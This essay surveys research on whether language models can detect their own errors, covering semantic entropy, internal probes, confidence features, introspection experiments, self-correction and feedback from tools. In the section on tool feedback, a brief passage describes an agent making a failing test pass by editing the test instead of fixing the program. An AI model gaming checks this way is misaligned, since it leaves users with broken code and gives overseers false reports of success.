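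A language model's average error on its own answers can be smaller when the model is more confidently wrong. Suppose one model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.01, while a second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If we measure the error on each answer as −log p, the first model's average error on its own answers is 0.056 nats and the second's is 0.673. If we instead measure their error on the answer in an atlas, "Canberra", the first model's is 4.605 nats and the second's is 0.916.

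A system can sometimes discover a fault by comparing its average error with the error its model predicts. This comparison can't help a language model that reads only its own output, because the actual and predicted errors are then always equal on average. The language model is much like the person whose sensory inputs always match her predictions, except that it produces its inputs itself.

An early mistake can lead to more mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, cites earlier research in which models that had hallucinated often then produced text consistent with the hallucination.

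A user who types that the capital of Australia is Canberra gives the model evidence it didn't generate itself. But users don't correct most hallucinations, and some of their corrections are wrong. If a model can detect errors without such help, the signal has to come from its own activity or from differences between its answers.

### Signals that a researcher reads

One way to look for a signal of error is to ask a model the same question several times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers went in the same group if each implied the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. They then calculated the entropy of the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, a split of seven and three has 0.61 nats, and ten answers with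 different meanings have 2.30 nats.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.79, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer will have higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats every time. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times, the entropy is zero. The ten answers share the same source of error, so their agreement doesn't show that they are correct. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

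*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a more recent paper in the same line of research, describes inconsistent answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. If that is right, semantic entropy mainly detects ignorance. It would miss the error of a model whose internal map puts Australia's capital in Sydney, because that model misrepresents Australia but would answer consistently.

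The model that answers the questions never receives the entropy score, so in this experiment only the researchers used it. Developers can build a similar check into a larger system, as Kalai and colleagues did when they made models answer twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. The system as a whole uses the signal, but it still doesn't check the answers against the facts.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten sets of questions. The probes worked best at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model on trivia questions, a probe at these tokens had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.75 for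 the best measure based on output probabilities.

The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, including on questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. On those questions, the model's activity contained information that favoured the right answer, but the model made little use of it and usually output a wrong one.

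A probe trained on one set of questions rarely did better than the model's output probabilities on another set, unless the two sets required similar skills. Probes trained to recognise different kinds of error were fairly good at identifying questions that drew many different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but scored only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. So the errors that semantic entropy misses also seem to be harder to detect from the model's internal states.

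Researchers used an answer key to train the probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so any connection to the facts came from the key rather than the model.

### Signals that the model uses

To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's Gemma 2 models. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature became active for names the model could recall facts about, such as Michael Jordan, and another for unfamiliar names, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same pair of features worked for athletes, films, songs and cities.

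Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made the smaller model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar things, and blocking that feature made it decline much less often. The original model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the familiar-name feature. The signal therefore passes the test of use, because changing it changes whether the model answers.

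Google trained the chat version of Gemma 2 on examples that encouraged it to decline questions it couldn't answer, but Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version from before this training. Training a model to admit ignorance may therefore work partly by connecting an existing signal to a new behaviour. Chat models don't always act on such signals, however. In a related chat model, Gemma 2B, the researchers looked only at questions that the model had answered rather than declined. Another feature, which responds to text about unknown or undisclosed things, distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

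Familiarity with a name is also an imperfect guide to whether a model can answer a question about it. In 2025, Anthropic traced what determines whether its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question, and found that it declines by default. Features that promote a reply such as "I can't answer" are active for any question unless features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppressed the default and the model declined.

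The same mechanism can cause a hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Its familiar-name features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised Karpathy, and they suppressed its default of declining to answer, although the model couldn't reliably name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This is like a brain that gives prediction errors too little weight, because the same fault causes the mistake and suppresses the warning. The researchers often had to change the features much more than they normally vary, so they probably found only part of the mechanism.

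The best evidence that models use a more general signal comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. The recorded confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

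To test whether confidence affects how often a model abstains, they changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between its activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was less confident, then added this difference to its activity on new questions or subtracted it. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when the difference was subtracted and on 7.0 per cent when it was added. Combining these rates with the accuracy of the answers shows that the model answered about 14 per cent of all questions wrongly after subtraction and 43 per cent after addition.

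The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The difference they added may therefore have included some general inclination to answer as well as confidence in the answer. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence.

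A model may also use such a signal poorly. When GPT-4o could abstain, its wrong answers fell from 36.3 to 13.4 per cent of questions, but its right answers fell further, from 63.7 to 30.0 per cent. The prompt partly explains this, since it wrongly warned that some questions might have no correct option. Even so, among the questions GPT-4o answered, the share it got right rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 per cent.

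These signals pass the tests of tracking and use but fail the test of contact, because they predict that an answer is likely to be wrong without checking it against anything. This works well for a stranger's birthday, where the model gives no date a high probability, but badly when the model has learned something false, because it then has no basis for giving the wrong answer a low probability.

### Can a model report on its own states?

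Other researchers have asked whether models can notice changes in their own activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, for example, uses a method called concept injection. The researchers find a pattern of activity that corresponds to a word, add it to the model's activity while the model is doing something else, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same method and tells the model that half the trials will contain an injected "thought" and half won't. Without the trials that have no injection, a model that always answered yes would seem to have perfect insight.

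*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models have "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models it tested. The paper acknowledges that nothing like an injected thought happens in a model's ordinary use.

Models may have more information about their own activity than appears in their answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally answered that it had noticed nothing, but its middle layers showed clear signs that it had detected the injections, and these signs weakened in the last layers before the output. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only a 0.6 per cent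 increase in false positives. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that a model can contain information that doesn't reach its answer.

An introspective signal about a model's own states can pass the test of contact, since those states are inside the model. But this doesn't give the model contact with the facts its answer is about. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model could correctly report that it was about to answer "Sydney", and how confident it was, without anything to indicate that the capital is Canberra.

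### Asking the model to check its answer

If a model has an error signal that it doesn't fully use, asking it to review its work might help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Each model answered a question, criticised its answer, and answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round.

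The researchers then used the correct answers to stop each model from revising once it was right. GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5 per cent. This comparison shows the value of an external check, but it overstates how well self-correction works, because accuracy cannot fall when right answers are never revised. On multiple-choice questions, a model could improve just by guessing until the check stopped it.

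Later results are more mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, again without outside help, and found that a second attempt improved average performance on every benchmark. The gains varied greatly between tasks and were largest on SAT problems, which ask for a setting of true-or-false variables that makes a logical formula true. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions.

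| Model and task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5 | 2.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9 | 0 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.8 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.6 | 9.3 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

Stav and colleagues suggest that SAT is different because its answers are easy to verify. If a model proposes that A is true and C is false for the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", it can find the mistake by checking the second bracket. The model's answer is about the formula, which is in the prompt, so rereading the prompt puts the model in contact with its target, whereas rereading a question about Australia's capital gives it no contact with Australia. Self-correction on SAT can therefore pass all three tests.

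A model can also fail to correct an error that it is able to recognise. Tsui showed 14 models the same error, once in the user's message and once as if the model had written it, and measured:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

In Tsui's simplest example, a model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message but not in its own output. Tsui measured this blind spot as the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, and found an average of 64.5 per cent. For example, if a model with an average blind spot reached the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error, it would reach it only 28.4 per cent of the time after its own.

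Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced it by 76.0 per cent. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the usual training examples, most of which show a finished answer with no corrections along the way. The training of models that reason at length includes many more corrections.

But Tsui planted these errors, and most were easy for the models to recognise. When Tsui collected errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. So the blind spot explains a small share of natural errors. For the rest, the models may have lacked the information they needed.

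Recent papers give reasons for caution about unaided self-correction. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture-puzzle reasoning, describes it as unreliable and cites earlier evidence that models correct their reasoning better when shown where the error is. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models' accuracy during self-correction starts to fall once their reasoning passes a certain length. Stronger models may gain less from a separate review because, as Stav and colleagues suggest, they already correct some mistakes while working out their first answer.

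### Feedback from tools

Developers can also build an agent by connecting a model to software that lets it act, for example by running a program, and returns the result. Suppose an agent's model has worked out that 17 × 24 is 418, but the agent then runs the calculation and receives 408. The model didn't generate the second number, so that number can contradict the model's answer in a way that the model's own output can't. If the agent then changes its answer, it has used a signal that tracks its error and comes from outside the model.

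Tsui found that models correct errors much more readily when the errors appear in a user's message. If models treat a tool's output similarly, a failed test should prompt a correction more reliably than a request to think again. Tsui didn't test tool outputs, so this is a guess.

A check can reveal only the kinds of error it tests for. Suppose an agent writes a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year. The rule gives the right result for every year from 1901 to 2099, so tests that use only those years will all pass. The program is still wrong about 1900 and 2100. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may reflect the same misunderstanding.

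A proof checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones, but not that the theorem is the intended one. A mathematician might ask a language model to prove that for every number n there is a prime greater than n. If the model writes the statement as "for every number n there is a prime greater than 1", the checker will accept a one-line proof that uses the number 2. The proof is correct, but the model has misrepresented the mathematician's request, and the checker can't detect this because it has no access to it.

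An agent may also remove a mismatch without correcting the error behind it. If its program fails a test, it can make the failure disappear by changing the test instead of correcting the program. The signal has then affected the agent's behaviour, but the program is still wrong. Developers can prevent this particular problem by not letting the agent edit the tests.

Searching gives a language model less direct contact with the world, because a search returns what people have written. Most people also have only this kind of contact with most facts about distant places, and it works when the writers had good evidence. But an outdated page would confirm an outdated answer, and a page that another language model wrote might repeat the same mistake, so agreement with either would be weak evidence that the answer is correct.

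| System | Does a signal track error? | Does the system use it? | Is there contact with what it represents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a researcher's probe | Yes, on tasks like those used to train the probe | No | No |
| Model that declines when its confidence is low | Yes, but poorly for confident errors | Yes | No |
| Model that checks an answer against the prompt | Yes, if the answer is easy to verify | Yes | Yes, if the prompt contains what the answer is about |
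| Model that checks a remembered fact | Weakly | Yes, but it may spoil right answers | No |
| Agent that runs code or a proof checker | Yes, for errors the check covers | Yes, if it revises its work | Yes, with the program or the formal statement |
| Agent that searches | Yes, if its sources are accurate | Yes, if it revises its answer | Indirectly, through what others wrote |

An agent that runs code or submits proofs comes closest to Gładziejewski's toy car, and it can meet his condition when its checks cover the error. A model that abstains when its confidence is low meets only part of the condition. That part is still valuable, because a user is better off hearing "I don't know" than receiving an invented date.

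### Does tool use supply what action provides?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that generative AI lacks something more basic than a tool, which is a way to test its models through action. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, compare generative AI with living organisms, which they also describe as having generative models. Organisms must use their models to control the actions that keep them alive, so the models must capture how those actions change what the organisms sense. Their actions then "constantly put their best models to the test". Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues call the models generative AI learns "passive", and argue that testing through action is essential for developing genuine understanding.

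The example of the two barking dogs supports part of this argument, since the listener had to make Bella bark to find out which dog set off the other. A model that learns from text has an advantage over someone who only records the barking, because text includes reports of what happened when people intervened. If someone has written about ringing Bella's doorbell, the model can learn from the result. But unlike the listener, it can't choose an experiment to check for a particular mistake in its own picture of the world.

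An agent can choose experiments. If it suspects that one part of a program causes a crash, it can disable that part and run the program again. If it controlled the doorbells and a microphone, it could also find out which dog sets off the other. This seems to answer the charge of passivity for things the agent can affect. Experiments help little with things it can't affect, such as the history of Australia, but people can't intervene in the past either.

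A person who finds an error can revise her model of the world as well as her current hypothesis, but an agent with fixed parameters can revise only its current answer. It may repeat the mistake in a new conversation that has no record of the error.

Written notes can partly make up for this. *More Yap Less Meaning* describes a method called Reflexion, which turns external feedback into written reflections that a model stores and consults on later attempts. Developers can also train a model on the results of its checks, which does change its parameters. The training process then detects the error and corrects the model, much as evolution might correct a frog. The finished model may be more accurate but no better at detecting its remaining errors.

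Pezzulo and colleagues also emphasise that an organism's interactions sustain its life. An agent that runs a faulty program doesn't risk death. This difference may matter for whether the agent understands anything, but it isn't obvious why it should matter for detecting errors. A failed test shows that the program is wrong even if the agent's survival isn't at stake. Gładziejewski also links prediction error to an organism's survival, but his toy car can detect errors in its map without being alive.

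A more important difference for error detection is that an organism receives sensory input all the time, while many agents check an answer only when something prompts them to. The person who took the tiger for a toy could discover her mistake without first doubting herself, because the tiger could move or roar while she was looking at it. An agent that searches only when its confidence is low will look up a stranger's birthday, but it may never look up the capital of Australia if its internal model wrongly assigns a high probability to Sydney. Developers can avoid this by making the agent check every factual claim, although each check takes time and money.
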